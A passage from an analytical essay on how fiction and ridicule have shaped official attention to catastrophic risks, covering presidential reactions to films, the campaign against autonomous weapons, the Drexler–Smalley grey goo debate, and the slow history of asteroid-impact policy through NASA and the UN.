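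At least three things from a single autumn could therefore help explain Reagan's later diplomacy: the film, the briefing and his growing sense of Soviet fear. His diary shows that he drew no new policy from the film at the time, but it does not rule out a slow effect on his feelings. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2018) similarly argues that *WarGames* reinforced Reagan's opposition to nuclear weapons without changing his mind.

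*The Day After* is a weak test of whether fiction can overcome ridicule, because nuclear war was already hard to dismiss as fantasy, even for critics who might call the film propaganda. Two cities had suffered nuclear attack, and both superpowers had built their defence policies around the danger.

### Clinton, Hancock and Biden

Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* describes a terrorist who releases an engineered virus in New York. According to press reports in 1998, Clinton read it and asked officials and experts how plausible it was. He met a group of scientists at the White House that April to discuss biological weapons, and in June he asked Congress for about $294 million more for defences against them. This account resembles the one about *WarGames*, which also prompted a question about plausibility. But the novel can at most have added urgency to existing efforts. The Aum Shinrikyo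 cult had attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, Clinton had signed a counter-terrorism directive the same year, and Congress had begun paying for cities to train for such attacks in 1996.

Hancock, the British health secretary during the COVID-19 pandemic, told the radio station LBC in February 2021 that he had learned from *Contagion*, a film about a pandemic, that once a vaccine exists, the fiercest arguments are over who gets it first. He said he had therefore insisted on ordering enough for every adult, though he added that the film was not his main source of advice. After the 2014 Ebola outbreak, Britain had set up a network to fund vaccines for epidemic diseases, and COVID-19 was already killing people when Hancock's department placed its orders. If his memory is right, *Contagion* affected the size of an order and the planning around it, but he already knew that pandemics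 happen.

President Biden was already worried about AI before he watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning*, whose villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine. His administration had published a "blueprint" for an AI bill of rights in October 2022 and summoned the heads of leading AI companies to the White House in May 2023, two months before the film's release. When Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched the film at Camp David. Reed said that if Biden had not been worried about AI before, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. He also described Biden seeing fake images of himself and hearing cloned voices, which were demonstrations of real systems.

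### The campaign against killer robots

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. The campaign against them is a better test than the presidential stories, because the campaigners had to persuade many governments and could not order anyone to look into the matter. Charli Carpenter, whose work on gatekeepers showed how much the choice of a central organisation matters, interviewed the campaign's leaders and attended its main events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). She had earlier described the campaign's relations with science fiction in *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014).

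By 2007, journalists were illustrating stories about military robots with *The Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica*. When the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of scientists and philosophers, asked disarmament organisations for help, the organisations refused. Carpenter reports that the hype was the reason. They worried that people would see the issue as science fiction or accuse them of stirring up Hollywood fears.

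This is unusually direct evidence that fear of ridicule affects gatekeepers. Campaigners gain little by admitting that, for fear of how it would look, they turned down a cause they later championed, so the admission is more credible. Evidence from the time also supports it, as the earliest statement on autonomous weapons by any such organisation anticipated that some readers would dismiss the subject as "science fiction". Campaigners may also have turned the cause down because fully autonomous weapons had no victims they could photograph or bring to a conference.

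The organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013, using the insult "killer robots" in their name. Marc Garlasco, a veteran campaigner, explained the choice to Carpenter by citing a lesson from *Game of Thrones*, that if someone calls you a name, you should wear it as armour. He thought it best to mention science fiction at once and then move on to the real world. The campaigners used "killer robots" with the press and "fully autonomous weapons" with governments and military lawyers. Their mascot was a friendly robot named David Wreckham. The coordinator, Mary Wareham, said they had stated in their first press release that "we're not talking about the Terminator".

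They were not entirely consistent. Carpenter's bibliography lists two pieces that Wareham published in 2014, "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" on the campaign's website and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots" on Human Rights Watch's.

In May 2014, delegates from 87 countries spoke at expert talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, held under a UN treaty that restricts certain conventional arms. Carpenter, who attended, heard no campaigner mention *RoboCop* or *The Terminator* on the floor. The speakers who mentioned them were defending the weapons or casting doubt on the campaign. Nils Melzer, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be "objective" rather than "demonizing". Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who favours developing the weapons, accused the campaign of "pathos" and "hype".

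The label did not keep the subject off the agenda. Carpenter counts six years between the scientists' first warnings and the launch of the campaign, but the Geneva meeting came only thirteen months after the launch. In 2016 governments turned their informal talks into a formal group of experts. Fear of ridicule seems to have hindered the cause mostly before the campaign existed, while potential supporters were deciding whether to join. Once respected organisations had taken up the cause, ridicule from opponents could not stop delegates from discussing it.

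### What the label does to public opinion

Campaigners and their critics both assumed that the words "killer robots" frightened people. Paul Scharre, an American analyst of autonomous weapons, wondered whether people would fear the machines at all if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films (quoted in ICDS, 2018).

Kevin Young and Carpenter tested the assumption in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), published in *International Studies Quarterly*, and summarised the results for Good Authority. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and varied two things:

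- **Wording.** Some respondents read about "autonomous weapons" and others about "killer robots".
- **Priming.** Half answered questions about which science-fiction films and series they had seen before giving their views on the weapons, and half answered them afterwards.

Neither treatment had a significant effect on the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and more so if the questions about films came first, but this held only for the most devoted viewers. Young and Carpenter call the effect on these fans strong but give no figure in their summary. Carpenter had also reported on the blog Duck of Minerva that support for a campaign to ban the weapons did not depend on whether she used the campaign's official name or a neutral description.

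A null result in a sample this size does not rule out a small effect. If about half of each group of 500 opposed the weapons, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500), or 3.2 percentage points. Differences of up to about six points could easily arise by chance, and the survey would probably miss a real shift of three or four. The finding about fans is weaker than it looks, because Young and Carpenter could randomise the order of the questions but not how many films people had watched, and fans may differ from other people in age or knowledge of technology.

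Asking people about films also exposes them slightly to fiction. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), by Calvert Jones and Celia Paris, reports three experiments that used dystopian stories themselves. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not cause the loss of trust in politics that critics expect.

All these experiments measured public opinion, but an official may worry more about colleagues and journalists. She may also avoid a subject because she fears a public reaction that would never come. In that case, Young and Carpenter's result would reassure her. Researchers also know relatively little about whether stories of AI influence different publics, and most surveys on AI weapons cover a single country, usually a Western one, according to *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode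 and colleagues, 2024).

### A question for experts or a label for opponents

The cases suggest that fiction raises attention when it leads an official to ask experts a question, and lowers it when it gives opponents a label for dismissing a warning. Reagan asked Vessey whether *WarGames* could happen. Melzer showed a picture from *Terminator 2* to make the other side look excitable. People who wanted to dismiss other warnings also had labels available, such as *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* for asteroids and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* for nanotechnology.

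American defence officials complicate this distinction. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Ian Reynolds (2023) collected examples of them using *The Terminator* to demand more attention for military AI. In 2016 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States would respond "if our competitors go to Terminators". General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum" and wondered how anyone would know what was in such a machine's mind. Both men used the label as advocates and could do so fairly safely, presumably because they held high office and were warning about foreign rivals, as defence officials ordinarily do.

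A label therefore does not always help opponents, and the same film can serve either side. *WarGames* differs from the other cases because somebody with access to the facts had to reply. Vessey could find out within a week whether outsiders could break into military computers, but no general could have settled Selva's question about a machine's mind even in a year. A president who asks whether a film about rogue AI could come true will get conflicting answers from equally distinguished scientists. This suggests that fiction helps most with risks whose mechanism experts can check, and least with those whose mechanism they dispute, even though the disputed risks need the most help. Five loosely documented cases are too few to confirm this.

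Fiction can also focus attention on the wrong thing. Reynolds worries that talk of Terminators draws officials' attention to future superintelligent machines and away from the software that already processes data and helps choose targets.

Stories about presidents are poor evidence for any general rule, partly because nobody records when a film has no effect. According to the White House's *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983), the Reagans watched *Return of the Jedi* two nights before *WarGames*. On the day *The Day After* was broadcast, Reagan noted that he had watched Errol Flynn in *Robin Hood*. No directive followed *Return of the Jedi* or *Robin Hood*. If a president asked his staff about a film and they told him it was nonsense, nobody would have much reason to repeat the story. People who repeat stories about a film's influence often benefit from them, because screenwriters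 like to have changed history and aides like their president to seem human.

Presidents also differ from the officials whom ridicule is supposed to silence. A junior diplomat cannot retell a film in a meeting and have a general report back the following week. Four of the five stories also end in domestic decisions. The exception is *The Day After*, if it contributed to the 1987 treaty, but Reagan's diary gives that claim little support. Nobody at the UN can order governments to investigate a hunch. Its members can ask the Secretary-General for a report, but one of them has to propose the request in front of the others and risk looking foolish. The Security Council was already meeting to discuss AI when the French foreign minister compared the technology to HAL 9000 in September 2026.

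## Grey goo and how a warning lost its credibility

No president ever asked his staff whether grey goo could happen. The scientists best able to answer were building the new field of nanotechnology, and some of them thought that even asking the question threatened their work.

*Engines of Creation*, the 1986 book in which the American engineer Eric Drexler introduced grey goo, was mostly enthusiastic about nanotechnology. Drexler started from the machinery of living cells, where a ribosome reads instructions from a strand of RNA and joins amino acids into a protein in the order given. He argued that engineers could design similar protein machines, then use them to build tougher ones that would survive heat, cold and dryness. These "assemblers" would hold molecules in position so that they bonded where the designer wanted. They could build almost any stable structure, including more assemblers.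 Drexler expected such developments to spread across the world within ten to fifty years.

He argued that such machines were feasible because molecular machines already exist and people can combine parts into complex machines. Cells were also evidence against some obvious objections. Heat makes molecules jitter, for example, but some cells copy DNA with less than one error in 100 billion operations. But ribosomes make only proteins, so they are little evidence that a machine could build diamond or steel in the same way.

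### Why copying mattered

An assembler has to copy itself to be useful, because one alone is too slow. An assembler that contained a billion carbon atoms and placed a million atoms a second would need 19 billion years to build an object weighing 12 grams, but only 1,000 seconds to build another assembler. If every copy did the same, the number of assemblers would double about every 17 minutes.

| Time | Doublings | Assemblers | Total mass |
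|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 69 billion | 1.4 milligrams |
| 18 hours | 66 | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 tonnes |
| 29 hours | 105 | 4 × 10³¹ | 800 billion tonnes, more than the carbon in all living things |
| 38 hours | 138 | 3 × 10⁴¹ | more than the Earth |

The same arithmetic applies to bacteria, some of which double every 20 minutes, but they have not consumed the planet because they run out of food, poison themselves with their own waste and get eaten. A growing clump also feeds only at its surface, which slows its growth. Grey goo would therefore require a machine that can find energy and raw materials outdoors and outcompete the organisms already there.

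Drexler wrote that tough artificial "bacteria" that ate almost anything could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Even sympathetic researchers doubted the speed. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls the scenario "global ecophagy", and its co-author Robert Freitas had calculated in 2000 that replicators working that fast would give off enough heat for people to notice them early, and that a spread slow enough to avoid immediate detection would take about 20 months.

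### A warning and a research budget

For over a decade this was a topic for enthusiasts and their critics, and by 1990 some critics were calling nanotechnology a cult. Then Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, took up the warning in *Wired* magazine. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines pose a danger that bombs do not, because they can copy themselves.

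Joy's standing helped him get attention. Markoff (2000) introduced him to newspaper readers as "an unlikely prophet" who was breaking ranks with his industry. But his essay also gave critics something to use against him by quoting a long passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) noted that "sensationalists" had pounced on the passage.

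His reasoning about nanotechnology was weaker than his reputation suggested. Physicists had once persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work. He changed his mind in 1999, when a physicist told him that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit components, had become practical. He concluded from this that the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, even though a molecule that switches a current is no closer to copying itself than a transistor is.

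The essay came at an awkward time for the field. In January 2000 President Clinton had announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative and asked Congress to fund it at about $500 million a year, nearly double existing spending. The initiative's supporters now had to explain why the public should pay for something that a famous technologist said might end life on Earth.

One of those supporters was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. He had also founded a company to commercialise carbon nanotubes. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, reports that Smalley believed speculation about dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology.

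### Fingers, enzymes and water

Smalley wrote in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001) that the world would "never" see Drexler's tiny robots. He argued that to control a reaction, an assembler would have to control every atom near the point where the bond forms, with a "finger" for each, and that the fingers would be too fat to fit because they are themselves made of atoms. In his view they would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off in the right place.

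*Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, a 1997 interview in the Los Angeles Times, already mentions both objections, so Smalley did not invent them to rescue the budget.

Drexler replied in an open letter that he had never proposed fingers and that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, would not need them. An assembler would position whole reactive molecules, he said, and the atoms within each molecule would stay bonded to their neighbours, as in ordinary chemistry. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the letter in December 2003 with three further letters.

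Smalley accepted the comparison but used it to argue against him. Enzymes and ribosomes work in water, he wrote, so they cannot make steel, a silicon crystal or anything that is unstable in water. A machine that used them would be limited to the materials of biology, and one that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that nobody had discovered.

Drexler answered that his design was a factory with conveyors and mechanical arms, and no enzymes. The arms would do an enzyme's job by holding molecules in the right alignment and keeping unwanted ones away. Smalley thought this was Drexler's central mistake. Pushing two molecules together usually produces some reaction, he wrote, but seldom the intended one, and he had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very few reactions would work reliably.

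Smalley overstated the point about water. Chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in nearly dry organic solvents. Drexler wrote in a June 2004 letter, reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), that he knew of no scientist willing to endorse Smalley's claim. The point about the short list is much harder to answer, because only experiments could show how long the list is, and Drexler had calculations but no machine.

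Smalley ended his last letter by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had read 30 essays by Houston schoolchildren. Nearly half of the children assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most were deeply worried.

### The prince and the Royal Society

The argument reached the British public through Prince Charles and the ETC Group, a campaign group based in Canada. In January 2003 the group published a report that called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. The report discussed runaway replication, but its case rested mainly on particles that companies were already selling without adequate safety tests.

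That April, newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo. He denied it in the *Independent on Sunday* in July 2004, writing that he had never used the expression and that belief in planet-eating robots belonged in "the realms of science fiction". He was concerned about nanotechnology, though, and compared its possible surprises to thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects. Newspapers had attributed the most ridiculous version of this worry to him, and he had to disown it before anyone would listen to the rest. This looks like the giggle factor, although he may have denied the reports simply because he never believed in grey goo.

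Within weeks of the headlines about the prince, the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine nanotechnology as a whole. Their report of July 2004 found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that self-replicating nanomachines were possible, and no interest in developing them among mainstream scientists or industry. It advised regulators to focus on nanoparticles. The publicity about grey goo may therefore have helped to get a less dramatic risk examined.

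### Boundary work or bad chemistry

Drexler's supporters thought they were the targets of what the sociologist Thomas Gieryn called boundary work. *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) describes how scientists gain from drawing a line between science and everything else. It wins them authority and career opportunities, denies these to people they call pseudoscientists, and keeps politicians from interfering in research. In this case, boundary work would mean protecting funds and reputations by declaring grey goo outside science.

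A scientist can have a selfish reason for making a correct objection, so the motive alone doesn't show that the critics were wrong. But if they objected only because of the chemistry, they should have rejected the promised benefits of assemblers as firmly as the dangers, and they should have had no reason to oppose a study of whether assemblers could work. Experts with less at stake should also have agreed with them.

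Smalley passes the first of these tests because he said assemblers were impossible, which ruled out the cures and cheap goods as well as the goo. The nanotechnology lobby as a whole does less well. The initiative's brochure was titled "Shaping the World Atom by Atom", and Sparrow (2007), in *Revolutionary and Familiar, Inevitable and Precarious*, found that enthusiasts often presented the technology as revolutionary in one argument and familiar in another. The New Atlantis (2004) claimed that politicians discussing nanotechnology's potential had molecular manufacturing in mind rather than "stain-free nano-pants". If so, the field was collecting money for a vision that its leaders called fantasy.

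The Royal Society's working group included members from outside the field and still saw no need to regulate grey goo. That supports the chemists' position, though the Society also represents scientists who wanted funding.

The clearest sign of boundary work comes from Congress. A draft of the American nanotechnology bill of 2003 called for a study of molecular manufacturing, which the final version changed to "molecular self-assembly". Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* reports that Mark Modzelewski, who spoke for the industry's trade group, explained to a reporter that neither legitimate scientists nor Congress had any interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute, so it had reason to publicise the remark, but a lobbyist had little to gain from inventing it. The final act still called for a second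 study, on responsible development, and listed self-replicating machines first among the topics to consider. Members of Congress were apparently willing to ask whether replicators needed rules, but not whether molecular manufacturing would work.

Journalists also contributed to the warning's loss of credibility. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, argue that the magazines covering the dispute reduced complicated uncertainties to two opposed camps. Although this made a good story, it left little room for a chemist who thought assemblers were possible in principle but a century away.

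Drexler's programme probably attracted so few chemists because nobody could tell them which experiment to do first. That does not explain why a lobbyist called the idea science fiction, or why Smalley ended a technical argument by talking about frightened children. Boundary work better explains both, as well as why so many people treated an open technical question as closed.

### Drexler's retreat and the verdict of 2006

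In June 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. A small factory could build a second one if its owner supplied prepared chemicals, power and instructions. Output could still grow exponentially, since each new factory could build more, but a factory left without these supplies would be harmless. The publisher's announcement, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), said that Drexler "admits" self-replicating machines are unnecessary.

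Drexler's retreat was limited. He had already described desktop factories in *Nanosystems*, his 1992 technical book, and had told Smalley that they contained no swarms of roaming nanobots. He also did not withdraw the claim that runaway replicators are physically possible. He and Phoenix gave up the idea that one might arise by accident, because they thought someone would have to build it deliberately and with great difficulty. They were more worried about people using molecular manufacturing to make weapons.

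In 2006, in a review of the national nanotechnology initiative ordered by Congress, a US National Research Council committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency that molecular manufacturing systems would achieve. The committee did not go as far as Smalley, who had called molecular manufacturing impossible, and it recommended funding researchers who could link the theory to experimental demonstrations. By then most people who had followed the debate had stopped paying attention. Smalley had died in October 2005, and the government's money was going to other kinds of nanotechnology.

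Governments set up a dedicated international body and some binding rules for nanoparticles that do not copy themselves, but not for grey goo. Materials can become more reactive when divided very finely, because more of their atoms are on the surface, and particles small enough to inhale may reach deep into the lungs. *Discerning Nanotech's Identiry* (2006), a blog post on how people were defining the field, reports that nearly 60 per cent of the products in a public inventory of nanotechnology related to health and fitness. In 2006 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, set up a working party on the safety of manufactured nanomaterials. The European Union later required cosmetics companies to mark nanomaterials in their ingredient lists.

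### A false alarm or a lost question

The case that ridicule removed a false alarm has grown stronger with time. Forty years after Drexler's book, nobody has built an assembler, and Joy's 20-year forecast period ended in 2020. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, criticised Smalley for denying both the promise and the peril, and predicted that molecular assembly would be helping to end poverty and disease by the 2020s. An accidental outbreak was never very plausible either, because a factory machine does not need to forage outdoors, and engineers would have to work hard to make it able to. Meanwhile, workers were handling nanotubes. In 2008, researchers who injected long nanotubes into the abdomens of mice found inflammation like that caused by asbestos. A regulator who chose in 2004 to spend her time on particles rather than grey goo was right to do so.

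A real question was arguably dismissed along with grey goo, because Smalley showed only that one kind of assembler would not work, and Drexler said he had never proposed that kind. *My Critique Of Drexler* harshly criticizes Drexler's social predictions but accepts that physical law allows manufacturing of the kind he described. The 2006 review left the matter open. If such factories are possible, someone could one day use them to build a dangerous replicator on purpose, and 40 years without an assembler is only modest evidence that none will be built in the next 40. A standing group of a few chemists and engineers, reporting every five years, would have cost very little. But an official who proposed one after 2003 would have had to explain her interest in something a Nobel laureate had compared to a bedtime story.

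The argument that grey goo was a false alarm is much stronger for the accident that made it famous. For replicators built deliberately, the argument that a useful warning was lost is stronger, though the loss so far seems small because a similar question has since come up in biology. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that life uses. Such bacteria might evade immune systems and have few natural predators, so they could spread through the environment much as Drexler's tough "bacteria" were supposed to. Some of the scientists had once worked towards creating mirror life. The group recommended that nobody build such an organism unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe.

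## Asteroid impact and the test of the focusing event

Asteroid risk was once ridiculed about as readily as grey goo, but two international groups now plan for impacts under UN auspices. People often credit Comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 with the change, but the timing of government action doesn't fit that explanation well. The comet's fragments hit Jupiter one after another in July 1994, leaving black spots as large as the Earth that were visible through back-yard telescopes, and the impacts were in the headlines for a week. If they had changed governments' minds, governments should have done little beforehand and a good deal soon afterwards. Congress had taken up the subject four years before the impacts, and NASA turned down a survey the year after them.

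### Warnings before the comet

Scientists had described the danger of asteroid impacts for decades without any effect on governments. The Harvard astronomer Fletcher Watson wrote about it in 1941. In the late 1960s, a class of engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out how to stop the asteroid Icarus, but Chapman writes that their study "led nowhere".

At a retreat in June 1980, NASA's advisers proposed studying the modern asteroid hazard. The Alvarez hypothesis, that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, dates from the same year, but Chapman knows of no evidence that the Alvarezes' work prompted the study. The study was a workshop at Snowmass, Colorado, in July 1981, where astronomers, engineers and military experts discussed how to find dangerous objects and how to destroy them with nuclear explosives.

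The participants drafted a 90-page report, which NASA never released. Chapman, who was a member of the workshop, interviewed those responsible and concluded that the chairman, the geologist Eugene Shoemaker, had taken on too much other work and never finished the report. Some people had suspected that NASA found it too controversial, and one participant had indeed worried that talk of nuclear weapons in space would be destabilising during the Cold War. Chapman admired Shoemaker, so he had little reason to invent an explanation that reflected badly on him.

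In 1989 an asteroid later named Asclepius passed near the Earth. A NASA press release called it a near miss and said that the asteroid would have hit if it had arrived six hours earlier. The claim about a hit was wrong, because the two orbits do not quite intersect, but the story made headlines around the world. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, the professional society of aerospace engineers, responded with a paper recommending a faster search and took it to the House science committee. In September 1990 the committee directed NASA to hold two workshops, one on finding asteroids and one on deflecting them. According to NASA's later report on the search, the paper led to this request from Congress.

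A minor event had therefore already drawn official attention, with help from engineers who lobbied and a receptive committee. The committee's chairman, George Brown, and his staff member Terry Dawson kept the subject under discussion in Congress for the next few years.

When Vice President Dan Quayle told a meeting of the same engineering society that he was concerned about asteroid impacts, columnists and humorists made fun of him. He is said to have been angry with Pete Worden, the aide who had arranged the speech, so the embarrassment evidently affected his staff too. But humorists had been laughing at Quayle long before he mentioned asteroids, and they might have been easier on a politician who was ridiculed less.

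### Two workshops and a cautious agency

David Morrison, a NASA astronomer, chaired the workshop on finding asteroids, which became known as the Spaceguard Survey after a fictional project in a novel by Arthur C. Clarke. Its report, published in early 1992, proposed six telescopes with mirrors 2.5 metres across. They would cost $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, or $300 million over 25 years, and in that time would find 90 per cent of the Earth-crossing asteroids more than a kilometre wide. Comets are harder to find, so even if none of the objects found was heading for the Earth, about a quarter of the original risk would remain.

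The press mocked the interception workshop, held at Los Alamos in early 1992. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, attended with his protégé Lowell Wood. Both had promoted the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's programme to shoot down Soviet missiles, which had lost much of its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed. Wood had co-written an analysis arguing that very small asteroids, which arrive often, were a great danger. Such objects are not very different from missiles, so many of the weapons researchers came with plans to use anti-missile technology against them.

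Astronomers at the meeting objected that small objects burn up in the atmosphere and only large ones matter. Other participants proposed using antimatter. Teller wanted to practise by deflecting a real asteroid with a bomb, which he called "experimentation". Chapman asked the organisers to leave his name off the report.

The organisers had also kept journalists out, which made journalists more curious. Newspapers and talk radio soon took up the suspicion that former Cold Warriors were looking for work, and some critics thought the astronomers just wanted new telescopes. Such suspicion is different from ridicule but can do as much damage. Carl Sagan, the best-known astronomer in the United States, took the hazard seriously but distrusted the remedy, because anyone who could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. He wondered whether astronomers should stop looking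 for asteroids. Governments had reason to be wary too. In 1996 *The New York Times* reported that Chinese officials were opposing a nuclear test ban partly on the grounds that they might need the weapons against asteroids.

NASA gave Congress brief, watered-down accounts of both workshops in the spring of 1993. It printed few copies of the reports and issued no press release. It had reportedly set aside $1.5 million for better searches, but less than $500,000 was left by the time it distributed the money.

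Chapman says NASA issued no press release at least partly because of the giggle factor and the controversy over Teller. He also says that Wesley Huntress, who ran NASA's space science, thought the hazard competed with the basic research he preferred, so it may have been a low priority. A press release costs almost nothing, so a shortage of money does not explain why NASA didn't issue one, but an official who does not want to pay for a programme has good reason not to advertise it. Either embarrassment or reluctance to fund the work could therefore explain NASA's silence, and Huntress may have felt both.

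By the summer of 1994, the asteroid hazard had been the subject of a congressional hearing, a costed plan, an international working group of astronomers and a paper in *Nature*. Work on it still lacked funding, and few people seemed to know about it. In a poll from early 1993, only a quarter of respondents had heard of the hazard.

### What Congress and NASA did after the comet

Before the last fragment had landed, Congress asked NASA for a plan to find the most dangerous asteroids. NASA again put Shoemaker in charge. He was again overcommitted, and the plan came nearly a year late. It proposed finding two-thirds of the threatening objects in ten years for about $60 million, which was much cheaper than Morrison's plan.

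By then the public had lost interest in the comet. The parties did not disagree about asteroids, but the Republicans had won control of the House and Dawson was no longer there to promote the subject. In August 1995 NASA quietly sent Congress the plan, recommending against starting the survey and citing pressure on its budget. The survey would have cost about $6 million a year, roughly 0.04 per cent of NASA's budget. Congress did not hold a hearing on the plan.

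This account is Chapman's, and two later ones seem to contradict it. Morrison (2002), in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, told the House science committee that it had mandated the survey in 1995. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall* (November 2000) says that NASA promised Congress in 1995 to identify all potentially dangerous objects within ten years. Chapman's version is more detailed and was written sooner after the event. NASA's *U.S. Congressional Hearings and Statements* (2008) also supports him, since it lists hearings in 1993, 1998 and 2002 but none in 1995. The later writers may have remembered a request for a ten-year plan as a commitment to carry it out. Even if somebody made a commitment, little money followed. NASA was spending between $1.4 million and $1.8 million a year on searches in 1998. Private donors were paying for most of Spacewatch, a leading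 search telescope in Arizona.

Shoemaker–Levy 9's collision with Jupiter was spectacular, but it met few of Birkland's conditions for a focusing event. It was not sudden, because astronomers discovered the comet in early 1993 and had time to prepare for the impacts. It also hurt nobody, so there were no victims to demand action. A sceptic could add that Jupiter is hit at least a thousand times as often as the Earth.

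The best argument for the comet's importance is that its effect was delayed. Congress's request that July produced a cheaper plan, and when NASA finally promised to do more, in 1998, it adopted that plan's goals. The comet may also have helped in Europe. In March 1996 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, whose members come from national parliaments, urged governments to support a survey. But Andrea Carusi, the astronomer who arranged the resolution, had been leading the international working group on the hazard since 1991. The comet probably made others more willing to listen to people like him, but it did not get the survey funded.

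### The false alarm and the films of 1998

On 11 March 1998 astronomers announced that an asteroid about a mile wide, 1997 XF11, would pass very close to the Earth in 2028 and had a small chance of hitting it. Some people took this to mean a chance of more than one in a thousand. A day later, after banner headlines around the world, other astronomers corrected the calculation and put the chance at zero.

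The mistake revived interest in Congress, although it cost astronomers some credibility with the press and could have made the subject more ridiculous. At a House subcommittee hearing on 21 May, members of both parties criticised NASA for neglecting the hazard. In July the agency announced an office for near-Earth objects at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. It also said it would roughly double its spending on searches, but Chapman, who had testified at the hearing, knew of no new money by October. Many experts thought even the promised amount was about half of what the survey needed.

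The false alarm probably worked better than the comet because it concerned the Earth and had a date attached. It also let congressmen make the routine complaint that a federal agency was neglecting its duty, which was safer than warning of killer asteroids and risking comparison with Quayle.

However, NASA had begun to act on the impact risk before the false alarm. Two bright comets, in 1996 and 1997, had increased its interest in objects that approach the Earth. In May 1997 its managers and advisers added "Destiny" to its research themes, with impacts as a high priority, and its strategic plan came to include finding 90 per cent of the large asteroids within ten years. Early in 1998 Carl Pilcher, the acting head of solar system exploration, appointed a panel to recommend better searches. The false alarm came, by coincidence, six days before the panel was due to meet on 17 March.

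The films' effect is harder to judge. *Deep Impact*, about a comet, opened on 8 May, less than two weeks before the hearing. *Armageddon*, about an asteroid the size of Texas, opened on 1 July, two weeks before NASA announced its new office. Chapman believed that the films were starting to force people to take the hazard more seriously. He also says that staff arranged the hearing hastily, and a subject already in the cinemas would have given them a reason to hurry. Nobody can separate the films' effect from that of the false alarm, because everything happened within four months. But earlier fiction on the subject had no comparable result. NBC broadcast a heavily promoted miniseries, *Asteroid*, in 1997, and Congress held no hearing that year.

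The films did not end the ridicule. More than two years later, the Los Angeles Times editorial reported that American astronomers were still struggling with "the giggle factor". It supported the search for asteroids but said that deflecting one might be more a premise for a Bruce Willis movie than a priority for Congress. An Associated Press reporter pursued a suspicion, which Chapman calls unfounded, that the astronomer Brian Marsden had created the XF11 scare to promote one of the films.

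Meanwhile the search went ahead. By mid-1998 LINEAR, an Air Force-funded telescope project in New Mexico, was making more than half of the world's discoveries. At the end of 2012, the United Nations' *Near-Earth objects, 2012-2013* (2012) estimated that there were 981 near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across and that astronomers had probably found 911 of them, or 93 per cent.

### The slow route through the UN

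The UN's involvement began with a conference in New York on 24–26 April 1995, according to the catalogue entry for the conference papers, *Near Earth Objects*. Chapman mistakenly places it in the spring of 1994, before the comet hit Jupiter that July, perhaps because planning had begun that year (Remo and Haubold, 2014). If planning began before July, the impact cannot have been the reason for the conference. One of the papers proposed the hazard index that later became the Torino scale.

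In 1999 a UN conference on space, UNISPACE III, called for better international coordination of work on near-Earth objects. Two years later COPUOS, the UN's committee on outer space, set up Action Team 14, named after the conference's fourteenth recommendation. Its members came from governments, space agencies and private organisations, and its job was to find gaps in existing work and suggest how to fill them.

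The team took twelve years to finish its work. In 2008 the Association of Space Explorers, a group of astronauts and cosmonauts, gave it a report proposing three bodies, one to issue warnings, one to plan missions and one to authorise them. Scientific American's *What are near-Earth objects?* quotes a speaker from around that time as saying that very few of the UN's 192 member states were aware of near-Earth objects. The team and the space subcommittee then followed a timetable that ran to 2011 and later to 2013.

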